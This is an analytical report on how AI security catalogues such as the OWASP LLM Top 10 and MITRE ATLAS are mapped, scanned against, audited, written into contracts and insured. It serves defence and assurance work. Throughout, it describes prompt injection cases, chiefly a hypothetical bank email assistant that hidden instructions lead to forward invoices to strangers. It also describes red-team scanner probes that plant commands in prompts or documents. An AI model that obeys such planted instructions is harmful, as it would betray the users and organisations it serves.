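| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
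| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (a certification for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The counts show how much of CSA's matrix each document covers, not how good the document is. NIST does badly partly because it leaves data centres and other infrastructure to separate publications, as Bregkou explains. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) describes a draft that supplemented ISO/IEC 42001 with two general ISO security standards, 27001 and 27002. If CSA kept that method for version 1.1, some of ISO's lead over NIST comes from those two standards.

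CSA opened that draft to public review until 10 July 2025, so anyone could object to a row before CSA released the mapping six weeks later.

### Did NIST or ISO endorse any of this?

Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, calls CSA's table "the official mapping". Reavis is CSA's chief executive, and the announcement mentions no role for ISO, so the mapping is official only in that CSA endorses it. Voicu wrote on CSA's blog in July 2026 that there was "no authoritative AICM-to-NIST crosswalk". CSA announced its NIST gap counts twelve days later, but those are also CSA's judgement.

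NIST publishes a list of other people's mappings to the AI RMF. Its staff check that each submission reflects the framework accurately and isn't an advertisement. NIST warns in *Crosswalk Documents* that inclusion "does not imply NIST endorsement" of the other resource, or that either text comprehensively covers the other. Neither OWASP nor CSA was on the list in June 2026. NIST also runs a formal programme for mappings to its publications, which it describes as a "consistent and authoritative way" to specify such relationships. A volunteer who publishes a table elsewhere doesn't have to meet the programme's requirements.

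Nothing in NIST's list or in OWASP's and CSA's announcements indicates that NIST or ISO has endorsed any row of the three mappings. When a compliance product displays LLM01 next to an ISO clause number, that pairing is the mapper's opinion.

### Prompt injection, from LLM01 to ISO/IEC 42001

Published links make it possible to follow prompt injection all the way from the OWASP list to the ISO standard:

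1. The chain starts at OWASP's LLM01:2026, "Prompt Injection".
2. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a community guide, links LLM01 to ATLAS technique AML.T0051, in which malicious prompts make a model "act in unintended ways". Apart from MITRE's insistence on an attacker, the two match closely.
3. The AWS sample project *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications — OMA mapping* tells developers to tag each LLM risk with "the closest NIST subcategory". For LLM01 this is often Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, which calls for regular evaluation of an AI system for safety risks.
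4. A crosswalk that Microsoft supplied and NIST hosts links the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It connects a NIST item on reviewing the risk management process, including "determining the frequency of periodic review", to clause 8.2, "AI risk assessment".

The reader has to fill in two missing links. The AWS project starts from LLM01, so a route through ATLAS works only if LLM01 and AML.T0051 are interchangeable. NIST's item on periodic review belongs to the Govern part of its framework, so reaching it from Measure 2.6 means moving from testing one system to reviewing how the whole organisation handles risk. Scarfone and colleagues warn against this kind of reasoning because A may support B in a different way than B supports C.

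The third step broadens the meaning most. An engineer can test for AML.T0051 by sending the assistant an email containing a prompt injection and checking whether it sends out the invoices. Measure 2.6 covers all kinds of safety risks, so an evaluation could satisfy it without including that test. The match is also debatable, because another mapper could reasonably have chosen Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience.

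When the chain reaches clause 8.2, the subject has shifted to a company's procedure. The bank could meet that clause by assessing its risks on schedule, recording hidden instructions as a risk and documenting its decision to accept that risk, even if its assistant kept forwarding invoices to strangers.

The chain of mappings from LLM01 (prompt injection) to ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful, since a bank that worries about prompt injection should include it in its risk assessment. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't necessarily cover LLM01. In NIST's terms, testing for prompt injection is at most an "example of" risk assessment, so a company can do a risk assessment without testing for prompt injection.

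Other rows in Microsoft's crosswalk also pair items that are only loosely related. One links NIST's item on decommissioning AI systems safely to ISO guidance titled "AI system operation and monitoring". The two cover different stages of a system's life, and a company could do one well and neglect the other.

Guilherme Junior's project also maps the LLM list directly to ISO/IEC 42001. This avoids the missing links, but ISO/IEC 42001 is still a management standard. CSA's matrix keeps the meaning narrower because it has a control specifically for prompt injection, AIS-15.

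### The same label for different risks

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so a new ranking gives old labels new meanings.

| Label | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

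Only LLM01 has meant the same thing in all three editions. Seven of the ten labels, including the three in the table, have stood for a different risk in each edition.

Suppose that in 2023 the bank restricted which customer records its assistant could read and wrote "LLM06: controls in place" in its risk register. A new security officer who checks that entry against the 2025 list will think the bank has limited what the assistant can do, while one who uses the 2026 list will think it has capped its spending on model queries. Either officer could approve the entry without noticing that nobody has looked at the risk they have in mind.

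Old and new risk numbers are both in use. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours. But in September 2026 a CrowdStrike guide still explained the 2023 list, version 1.1, and suggested that teams map it to their internal controls and risk registers. Cyber Security News, in an article on the 2026 edition, labels unbounded consumption LLM10, the number it had in the 2025 list. The AWS project links LLM10 to a spending budget. This fits the 2025 list, but LLM10 is now improper output handling, and a spending budget would do little for that risk.

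OWASP doesn't state on the crosswalk's page which edition of its LLM list the crosswalk uses. A month after the 2026 release, the page's menu still offered only the 2025 and 2023/24 lists, although a link to the new edition appeared further down. Guilherme Junior's April version used the 2025 numbers, so a user of the September version needs to check which edition its numbers come from before copying a row.

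Writing LLM06:2025 instead of LLM06 solves most of the problem, as long as everyone keeps the year when they copy the label into a spreadsheet, but it doesn't address changes in an entry's scope. Real Python explains that OWASP renamed system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure to cover any context that an attacker can read back and that was never meant for users. A control that protects only the system prompt therefore no longer covers the whole entry, and a mapper who updates the number without rereading the text will miss the change.

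ATLAS avoids the numbering problem because its identifiers aren't ranks. MITRE created the tactic Persistence, AML.TA0006, in January 2022 and was still revising its entry under that number in April 2025. The entry links to ATT&CK, which MITRE also maintains.

### What the links are worth

Crosswalks to a single list save work, because mapping 25 frameworks to the list takes 25 tables, while mapping them to one another in pairs would take 300. A company that follows three or four of the frameworks can use the list as an index to find the relevant passages in each. It can't use the list to prove that meeting one framework satisfies another, because two passages that map to the same item don't necessarily match each other.

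The work these crosswalks save also makes the OWASP list hard to replace. A rival list with ten better entries would need 250 comparisons between entries and frameworks to be as convenient, and each comparison may involve several controls. In strict mode, the AWS project's tool rejects a code change if a recorded risk lacks an OWASP label or a NIST subcategory, so a developer who preferred the rival list would have to alter the tool or keep both sets of labels.

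The work of switching to another list discourages people from leaving OWASP, whether or not its ten risks are the right ones. Staying also takes work, since everyone with an existing mapping had to check it again after the 2026 reordering.

OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and AIUC-1 are linked by cross-references, which can look to a buyer like agreement among independent experts. OWASP's Appendix A includes a mapping to CSA's matrix, and CSA's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* tells companies to incorporate guidance from frameworks "like NIST AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP LLM Top 10" in their audit policies. OWASP maps its agentic list to AIUC-1 in both directions, and CSA also maps its matrix to AIUC-1.

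A crosswalk shows a buyer that people at these organisations read each other's documents and found common subjects. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each organisation had identified the same risk separately, from its own incidents or tests, before anyone drew up a table. Once they consult each other's lists, an omission in one can spread to the rest, and the mappings between them will still look complete.

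A mapping is more useful to a buyer when it records mismatches. CSA's comparison with AIUC-1 found 104 controls with a full gap. According to Bregkou, AIUC-1 leaves 97 of those to general security standards by design. The other seven are specific to AI, and one of them is the control for prompt injection. A company relying on the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1 could see from the prompt injection row of the mapping what to add.

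## How scanners and red-team reports use the catalogue labels

A bank can use a crosswalk to find which documents mention prompt injection, but someone has to attack the bank's email assistant to learn whether it is vulnerable. Security teams can automate much of this work with scanners, which send prepared attack inputs to an AI system and score the responses. Many scanners then sort the results by OWASP or ATLAS label. Each scanner's developers decide what to send and what counts as a failure, so two scanners can test quite different things under the same label.

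### From an attack to a line in a report

garak is a free scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. It has more than 190 "probes", according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A probe is a set of prompts for one kind of attack. A scan with the probe HijackHateHumans has five steps:

1. The probe supplies the prompts. Each is a harmless request with a command mixed in, which tells the model to repeat a set string about hating humans.
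2. garak sends every prompt to the model several times (five by default).
3. A detector searches each response for the string. A response that contains it counts as a successful attack.
4. garak reads the tags in the probe's code. HijackHateHumans has eleven, including "owasp:llm01" and two for the EU AI Act.
5. garak writes a report, which the user can group by OWASP category. As garak's *Reporting* explains, results also get grades from 1 (worst) to 5, and garak combines grades by taking the lowest, so that good results don't hide an important failure.

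The person who writes a garak probe chooses its OWASP tag. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to put tags in the code, and garak's maintainers review each probe before accepting it. OWASP is not involved. NVIDIA's list of tag sources includes OWASP, CWE and the EU AI Act but not ATLAS, so a tester who wants ATLAS numbers may have to add them by hand.

In promptfoo, another open-source tool, the user can enter the label "owasp:llm:01" in the settings file to select the plugins that promptfoo's developers have assigned to prompt injection. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each of which generates attack inputs. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how one model then writes an attack to suit the application, the target model responds, and a third model grades the response.

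Microsoft's PyRIT is designed for longer attacks. *Garak*, a page on a third-party wiki, contrasts PyRIT's multi-turn conversations with garak's fixed catalogue. Each new message in a conversation can depend on the target's last answer, so the number of inputs sent under a label can vary between runs.

Kim reports in *Promptfoo* that OpenAI bought promptfoo in March 2026. If that is right, all three tools belong to companies that also build AI models. The tools' code is open, so outsiders can at least check whether the tests are too easy.

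### What counts as an LLM01 test

In garak, the "owasp:llm01" tag is on HijackHateHumans and also on a group of probes that plant instructions in a document, which is closer to the invoice email. In one of these indirect-injection probes, the model has to summarise some facts about the Eiffel Tower that include a planted instruction to print a false sentence, such as that the tower burned down in 2029. The attack succeeds if the sentence appears in the summary.

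Neither kind of probe checks whether an assistant would send invoices to a stranger, so the bank's assistant could pass both and still misuse its mail tool. It could also fail both even if the mail system blocks every unauthorised message.

| Tool | Inputs behind "LLM01" | How the tool recognises a success |
|---|---|---|
| garak, direct probes | Requests with a command mixed in | The response contains a set string |
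| garak, indirect probes | Documents with a planted instruction | The response contains a trigger phrase |
| promptfoo | Inputs generated for the application | A grading model decides |

Scanners also differ in how many prompts or tests they use. garak's maintainers regard thirty prompts as a reasonable minimum for a new probe. In promptfoo, the user sets the number of tests per plugin, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. autoattack, a smaller open-source scanner, has 56 probes under LLM01, and Giskard's *Prompt Injection* lists a different set. The default configuration of NVIDIA's garak-based auditing service makes about 29,000 requests across all risks, according to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*.

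OWASP's renumbering affects scanners too. NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* shows users how to set up an "owasp-llm06-scan" without giving the year of the list. Excessive agency is now LLM03, but promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list still labels it LLM06, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the 2023 list, labels it LLM08.

Some tools name the edition of the catalogue they use. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* gives the tag as "owasp:llm-top-10-2025:LLM01". The web scanner ZAP has separate tags for the 2017 and 2021 OWASP web lists, according to ZAP's *Alert Tags*. For ATLAS, ZIRAN's *MITRE ATLAS Mapping* states that the tool uses the October 2025 release, so users know it lacks any technique MITRE has added since.

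### An invented example: six successes in 200

Suppose the bank's scanner sends the assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards invoices in six cases. The attack success rate is 6 / 200 = 3%. This is below the scanner's 5% pass mark, so the report shows a green tick next to "LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection". These figures are invented, but real results also depend heavily on the tool.

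The scanner took only the risk's name and number from OWASP. It supplied the emails, the definition of success and the pass mark itself, and none of these are in the Top 10. Under garak's rule, a single successful attack results in a FAIL, so the same six emails would have produced a cross instead of a tick.

The number of successful attacks a scanner reports can depend on a setting. A garak detector scores each response between 0 and 1, and a sample configuration from NVIDIA sets the cut-off for a successful attack at 0.5.

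The choice of emails matters just as much. If the tester adds 200 old attacks that any current model resists, the rate falls to 6 / 400 = 1.5%, even though the assistant is no safer.

The measured rate is also quite uncertain because it comes from only 200 emails. If they were a random sample of the attacks the bank expects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate could be above the pass mark. garak calculates such intervals by default once a sample has at least 30 results.

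An attacker can also try again. Suppose the 200 emails were 40 different texts, each sent five times. The six successes must then involve at least two texts and at most six, so between 5% and 15% of the texts worked at least once. garak reports this figure as "hit@5", because the overall rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker. If every email had an independent 3% chance, an attacker who sent 23 would have about an even chance of at least one success:

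1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50.

A manager who reads the bank's report probably knows OWASP but has never heard of the scanner. The heading "LLM01:2026" makes it look as if OWASP set the 5% pass mark. If the heading were "Vendor test set B", the manager would ask what was in the test set.

### A benchmark with ten prompts per risk

Researchers also use the OWASP categories to organise their tests. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) followed OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide to write 100 adversarial prompts, ten for each category in the 2025 edition. They tried the prompts on five of Meta's general Llama models and five "Llama Guard" models, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

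They asked each model "is this prompt safe or not?", allowed it ten tokens (word fragments) for the answer, and counted a detection if the answer contained the word "unsafe". They did not measure whether the attacks worked.

| Model | Prompts detected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 33 |
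| Llama-Guard-3-8B-INT8 | 28 |
| Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision | 28 |
| Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 0 |

Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small, specialised models often beat larger general ones at security tasks, but their test design gives that conclusion little support. Every prompt was adversarial, so a model that answered "unsafe" to everything, even an ordinary invoice, would have scored 100. The two scores of zero are also hard to interpret, because those models weren't trained to follow instructions and may have continued the text without giving a verdict, which the scoring treats as "safe".

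The results by category are even weaker evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected all ten prompt injections and none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt. The paper calls the model "highly resilient" to direct prompt injection, but it tested only whether the model recognized the attacks. A model may call an email unsafe when asked and still follow its instructions while drafting a reply. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 69%.

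The benchmark has prompts for all ten OWASP risks, but some of the risks don't suit this kind of test. Supply chain risk, for example, includes a company installing a model file that somebody has tampered with. The benchmark tests only whether a model recognises suspicious text on the subject, such as a prompt about unverified files. Llama-3.2-1B scored 100% on this category, but a company can't tell from that score whether the file it installed has been altered.

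### Labels in published findings

AVID, a public database of AI failures, publishes individual scan results. According to AVID's *Database*, its records can link to ATLAS and other taxonomies. Two records from 2026 give garak results for HijackHateHumans, the probe with the LLM01 tag. In one, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct withstood 37 of 256 attempts (14.5%) (AVID, 2026). In the other, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an older model, withstood 98 of 256 (38.3%). Both records list Together AI as the deployer.

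Readers can compare these models because both records name the same probe and detector and give the counts. The OWASP label alone wouldn't allow that, since "LLM01: failed" would describe both models. The seriousness of a result also depends on the tool's standards. garak puts this probe in its second tier, where the warning sign is a poor score relative to other models. A model with Kimi's result, where 62% of the attempts succeeded, might therefore get no warning if other models did as badly.

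A red-team report also covers manual attacks. In a report on the invoice assistant, the tester could label each step of the attack with its ATLAS ID and file the finding under LLM01:2026, with a severity rating and the steps to reproduce it.

These labels save the bank work. It can match findings from different testing firms, as ATT&CK numbers already allow, and it can also ask one firm to test for prompt injection and another for data leaks. It can assign the mail tool's permissions to one team and the handling of incoming text to another. Vendors advertise this benefit. Praxen's *OWASP Gen AI Security* promises results in language "your security team already speaks", and Onyx, which sells security for AI agents, says that ATLAS labels let it describe coverage in terms a security team can audit.

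Comparing success rates across tools is much riskier. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* warns that a rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that a rate may not be reproducible from one session to the next. It also argues that a banking chatbot needs banking prompts, so its rate shouldn't be compared with that of an unrelated application.

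Cunningham reports that MITRE's Secure AI project has begun to write playbooks that carry out attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to CALDERA. Testers could then use attacks from the organisation that maintains ATLAS, but they would still have to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable.

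### OWASP's own guide asks for more than a scan

OWASP published its GenAI Red Teaming Guide in January 2025. Vanessa Sauter of promptfoo summarises its four areas as evaluating the model, testing the implementation, assessing the infrastructure and analysing behaviour at runtime. Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list gives more detail:

- **Model:** alignment, robustness, bias and risks to data.
- **Implementation:** access controls, content filters and the security of the documents from which the model retrieves text.
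- **System:** the whole application, including its supply chain, limits on resources and ways out of a sandbox (an isolated environment).
- **Runtime:** the live system, including social engineering, interactions between agents, and people who rely on it too much.

For the invoice assistant, this means testing the mail server's permissions and watching what employees do with the drafts, as well as sending the assistant malicious emails. Promptfoo has a single setting, "owasp:llm:redteam", to automate testing across all four phases. Automation can cover much of the first two, but generated prompts won't show whether an employee would notice a changed account number before paying a supplier.

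### What "full coverage" can mean

Promptfoo's users can also select the entire OWASP LLM Top 10 with one setting and get a report card covering all ten risks. The tests match some of these risks only loosely. Promptfoo acknowledges that it can't prevent training data poisoning and can only help detect its effects. Its plugins for that risk look for harmful output, overreliance and hallucination, and it also uses the last two to test for misinformation. A company could therefore get good marks for both risks largely from the same tests, without anyone having looked at the training data.

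ATLAS coverage has similar problems. Promptfoo's page on ATLAS lists checks for 15 of the 16 tactics and marks AI Model Access as a gap with "no direct checks", but later describes a configuration as testing a system "against all MITRE ATLAS tactics". A tactic also counts as covered if it has at least one check, even if many of its techniques have none.

Promptfoo's tests for one of the mapped tactics, Resource Development, hardly fit it. The tactic covers an attacker's preparations, such as acquiring tools or infrastructure, but the tests ask the target for help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. A chatbot should refuse such requests, but its refusal wouldn't stop an outsider from setting up the address that will receive the stolen invoices.

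The OWASP Top 10 is an awareness document with no requirements to comply with, but some tool descriptions still mention compliance. autoattack describes a run with its OWASP setting as a "targeted compliance assessment", and LLMrecon (2026) advertises "OWASP Top 10 2025 compliance".

*MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner* maps each attack to ATLAS, OWASP, NIST and the EU AI Act, so one campaign produces "coverage metrics" for several frameworks. Its OWASP numbers match the 2023 edition, although the page also refers to ATLAS additions from October 2025. It links prompt injection to two items in the Map part of the NIST framework, whereas the AWS project links it to Measure 2.6.

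A buyer can judge a coverage claim only if the report also gives the catalogue edition, the tool's version, the number of inputs for each category and the number of successes. The tool's version matters because garak's scores change as its developers add harder probes. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* tells users to compare overall scores only between runs with the same version and settings, which they can check using a checksum that garak prints. The document also calls relying on the overall score instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions".

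## How audits, contracts and insurers use the catalogues

The bank's auditor, customers and insurer all need criteria to judge whether its email assistant is safe enough to rely on. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the bank to assess its AI risks, but an auditor needs specific attacks to ask about. The OWASP LLM Top 10 names ten risks, so an auditor can easily draw questions from it, even though OWASP wrote it to raise awareness.

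### From LLM01 to an audit finding

Suppose the auditor has to decide whether the assistant is "protected against prompt injection". tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* lists the measures in the 2025 edition of the OWASP entry as privilege controls, fixed checks on the output, human approval for high-risk actions, separation of outside content, and adversarial testing. The auditor picks human approval and asks whether an employee approves every email the assistant sends outside the bank. This question adds to OWASP's text, because the auditor has decided that sending email outside the bank is a high-risk action.

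The bank could answer with several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A written policy that requires approval | The bank has decided on the rule |
| The mail system's settings | The rule was on when the auditor looked |
| A sample of sent messages with approval records | Employees followed the rule over a period |
| A test with malicious emails | The rule stopped those attacks on that day |

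An auditor could write "protected against prompt injection: yes" after seeing any one of these pieces of evidence, and a customer who reads only that line can't tell which one the auditor saw. Even the approval records leave some doubt, since an employee who approves eighty drafts a day may not notice a strange address. A more useful finding would be that the mail system blocked all 40 test messages in March, but that nobody tested emails with attachments.

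*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives a fuller example. AIUC runs AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. In the example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company being audited shows the auditor which tools the agent may use (D003.1 in AIUC-1), its transaction limits (D003.2) and records of its tool calls (D003.3). A separate test (D004.1) checks whether the agent can be made to exceed its authority. The audit report then lists the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The financial institution decides whether to accept that risk.

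### What each scheme checks

The main certification schemes for AI security use the catalogues in different ways and accept different evidence.

| Scheme | Role of the catalogues | What is behind the certificate or listing |
|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Guidance names the OWASP LLM Top 10 | The company's own answers |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The same | The answers and an outside audit |
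| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company can use them in its risk assessment | An audit of how the organisation manages AI |
| HITRUST AI certification | Three OWASP texts are part of HITRUST's framework | An assessment of up to 44 AI requirements |
| AIUC-1 | Requirements map to ATLAS and OWASP lists | An audit and attacks on the agent |

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, about how it implements the controls in the alliance's matrix. This involves no third-party audit, according to the alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The company can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, a tool that awards a badge. According to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025), the tool was first built for cloud self-assessments, uses a language model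 to grade each answer and shares the scores privately with the company. It grades what the company has written, so a well-described approval rule could score well even if nobody had switched it on.

Level 2 adds an outside auditor. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists three components at the November 2025 launch: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. The certificate meant that an accredited body had examined the management system, but none of the three was an independent test of the AI controls. CSA has since added routes through ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an audit report on a service company's general controls. It now describes the extra AI controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed". Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) requires the certification auditor to make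 the submission, so a company at least cannot send in a certificate by itself.

One audit can also serve as evidence in another. In its auditing guidelines for model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether technical safeguards are in place and to review reports such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 where they apply. Using these reports saves work, but if the earlier auditor accepted a written policy as evidence, the next auditor may be relying indirectly on the same policy.

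An ISO/IEC 42001 audit assesses an organisation, while an AIUC-1 audit assesses a specific agent, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, which audits against both standards.

### HITRUST and the three OWASP texts

HITRUST, a US certification body, gives OWASP's lists a more formal role. It compared 21 sources to draft its AI requirements, but marks only three as "harmonized" into version 11.4.0 of its general security framework. All three are from OWASP: the LLM Top 10, the Machine Learning Top 10 and the AI Exchange. HITRUST also analysed ATLAS's mitigations, NIST's taxonomy, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NSA guidance, but had not harmonised any of them at that point.

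A company with the certificate has not necessarily dealt with all ten OWASP risks. HITRUST didn't aim to cover every mitigation in its sources, and it removed advice that concerned ordinary IT security or systems not yet in use. It also worked from version 1.1 of the LLM list, which dates from 2023. A certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general HITRUST assessment it is attached to.

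Prompt injection is one of the 13 threats that HITRUST considers. Its requirements include filtering inputs, giving a generative model only the privileges it needs, and carrying out "security evaluations such as AI red teaming". HITRUST says these evaluations should answer the question "Are the countermeasures working?" Their results give an assessor better evidence than a policy can, though their value depends on who chose the attacks.

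ATLAS has influenced the choice of controls more than it has influenced the certificates. *SAFEAI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), written for MITRE, combines ATLAS with NIST standards so that organisations can select and assess controls for the AI threats they face. An assessor could start from AML.T0051 and look for the NIST controls that should limit it.

### AIUC-1 and its conflicts of interest

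AIUC-1 requires adversarial testing of the agent as well as documentation. Sigman says most companies finish the process in four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them and runs the adversarial tests. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. UiPath, which sells automation software, reports that third-party evaluators tested its products on more than 2,000 risk scenarios before it was certified in March 2026. A buyer would also need to know how many of those attacks succeeded.

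In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at AIUC-1's safety and society sections, where documentation alone can satisfy some controls. The company being certified also chooses which agent to submit, so it could certify a chatbot that answers questions but sell a bank an uncertified assistant that sends email.

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on insured agents that failed. That gives AIUC a real incentive to test carefully, but a weaker one when a certified company doesn't buy its insurance.

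Cisco's and CSA's mappings appear to conflict on whether AIUC-1 covers prompt injection. Cisco links direct prompt injection, as defined in its own taxonomy, to three requirements: third-party testing of robustness (B001), detection of adversarial input (B002) and real-time input filtering (B005). The full gap in CSA's mapping suggests that AIUC-1 doesn't cover it, but CSA's control may demand something that the three requirements don't, so the bank would have to read both texts. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) compares the certification with the agentic Top 10 and identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity and the containment of running agents.

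The OWASP AI Exchange also advertises the "First and only AI security certification" on its home page, but gives no criteria, tests or assessor there and doesn't state whether it certifies people or systems. If it certifies systems, it isn't the only one, because HITRUST and AIUC-1 do too.

### Is a shared list better than private ones?

OWASP lists the focus of both AI Top 10s as "awareness" in its description of the AISVS. An auditor who treats LLM01 as a requirement is therefore using the list for a purpose OWASP assigned to the AISVS.

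Assessors can reasonably defend using a shared catalogue. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that no two evaluations of AI tools will be alike, but argues that the industry benefits from "a common standard" backed by an established organisation. HITRUST says that comparing many outside sources helped it reduce its own bias. If every auditor wrote a private list, a supplier could look for an auditor whose list omitted the supplier's weakest area. With a shared list, customers can see when a report covers only nine of the ten risks and ask about the missing one.

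This is a good reason to take the questions from OWASP, but not to let each auditor decide privately what counts as a pass. HITRUST itself writes that the industry is "not lacking in AI standards" but lacks reliable ways to measure whether companies have implemented them. In his newsletter Resilient Cyber, Chris Hughes, who belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, praises AIUC-1 for turning ATLAS's attack patterns into testable requirements. He also expects large companies to struggle to prove that they have the controls.

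If every auditor works from a shared list and asks the same ten questions, however, the companies they audit can all have the same undetected weaknesses. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

### Questionnaires and contracts

The AI-CAIQ is a public example of a procurement questionnaire. CSA suggests that buyers use the answers in its registry to compare suppliers and decide what to investigate further, which is a sensible use of self-reported answers.

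Buyers also use the catalogues to specify tests. Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, says its method aligns with the OWASP LLM Top 10 but also covers the surrounding application, the data the AI system can reach and the actions it can perform. AppSec Labs puts OWASP and CWE numbers beside its checks, and leaves a check unnumbered when it can't defend a match. One check under LLM02 requires a tester to follow data across systems and compare what happens with what the contract allows, which a scanner can't do.

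A contract can make the list binding even though OWASP can't. Suppose the bank buys its assistant under a contract that says, "The supplier shall comply with the current OWASP LLM Top 10." The supplier would have trouble knowing what it had agreed to, because the list sets no requirements and a new edition could change its obligations, as under PCI DSS in 2009. Some of the risks also depend on the bank, which decides what the assistant may read and where it may send mail.

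A better clause would use the list to choose the subject and then state the duty. For prompt injection, the supplier could agree to:

- block messages to addresses that the bank hasn't approved;
- run an agreed set of attacks before each release;
- give the bank the full results, including the failures;
- repeat the tests when it changes the model or the mail tool.

Either side could check whether the supplier had done these things, but the bank would still have to test its own installation. AIUC likewise tells financial institutions that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that the customer has configured and controlled the system properly.

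The OWASP list could matter in a lawsuit even if no contract mentions it. If the assistant sent a customer's invoices to a criminal, the customer might argue that the bank had failed to take reasonable care. LLM01 would help the customer show that the bank should have foreseen the attack, since OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition. It would be less useful for showing which precautions the bank should have taken, because the entry suggests several measures but sets no minimum for an email assistant.

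The bank might also cite the list in its defence to argue that it had followed common practice. In US negligence law, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. The customer's lawyer could answer that OWASP calls the list an awareness document and publishes more detailed controls elsewhere. A record of tests on the bank's own assistant would be a stronger defence than a checklist with LLM01 ticked.

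### Which risks insurers say they cover

The AIUC-1 certification connects the catalogues to insurance most directly, because AIUC maps the certification's requirements to the catalogues and sells insurance to companies that pass. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, advertises its AIUC-1 certification together with "AI Insurance".

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider market as of May 2026. It compares 55 threats, mostly from OWASP lists and ATLAS, with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or additions to policies, six older types of insurance such as cyber and crime, and six exclusions, which remove AI losses from a policy. Three people independently coded each combination from public material, with language models helping to find sources.

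| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not applicable, or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

"Silent" means that a policy neither clearly covers the loss nor excludes it, so a claim would depend on disputed wording. "Covered" is a generous category, because coders who saw hallucination named on an insurer's product page counted it as covered without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the 243 as an upper limit and do not predict which claims insurers would pay.

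Two products account for more than a third of the covered combinations. AIUC's policy covers 44 and an AI addition to Coalition's cyber insurance covers 41. Intellectual property infringement and model evasion, in which an attacker designs inputs to make a model err, were covered most widely, by nine products each. Hallucination, disclosure of sensitive information and data poisoning were each covered by eight. Attacks that run up the victim's computing bill, which OWASP includes under unbounded consumption, were mostly in the silent group.

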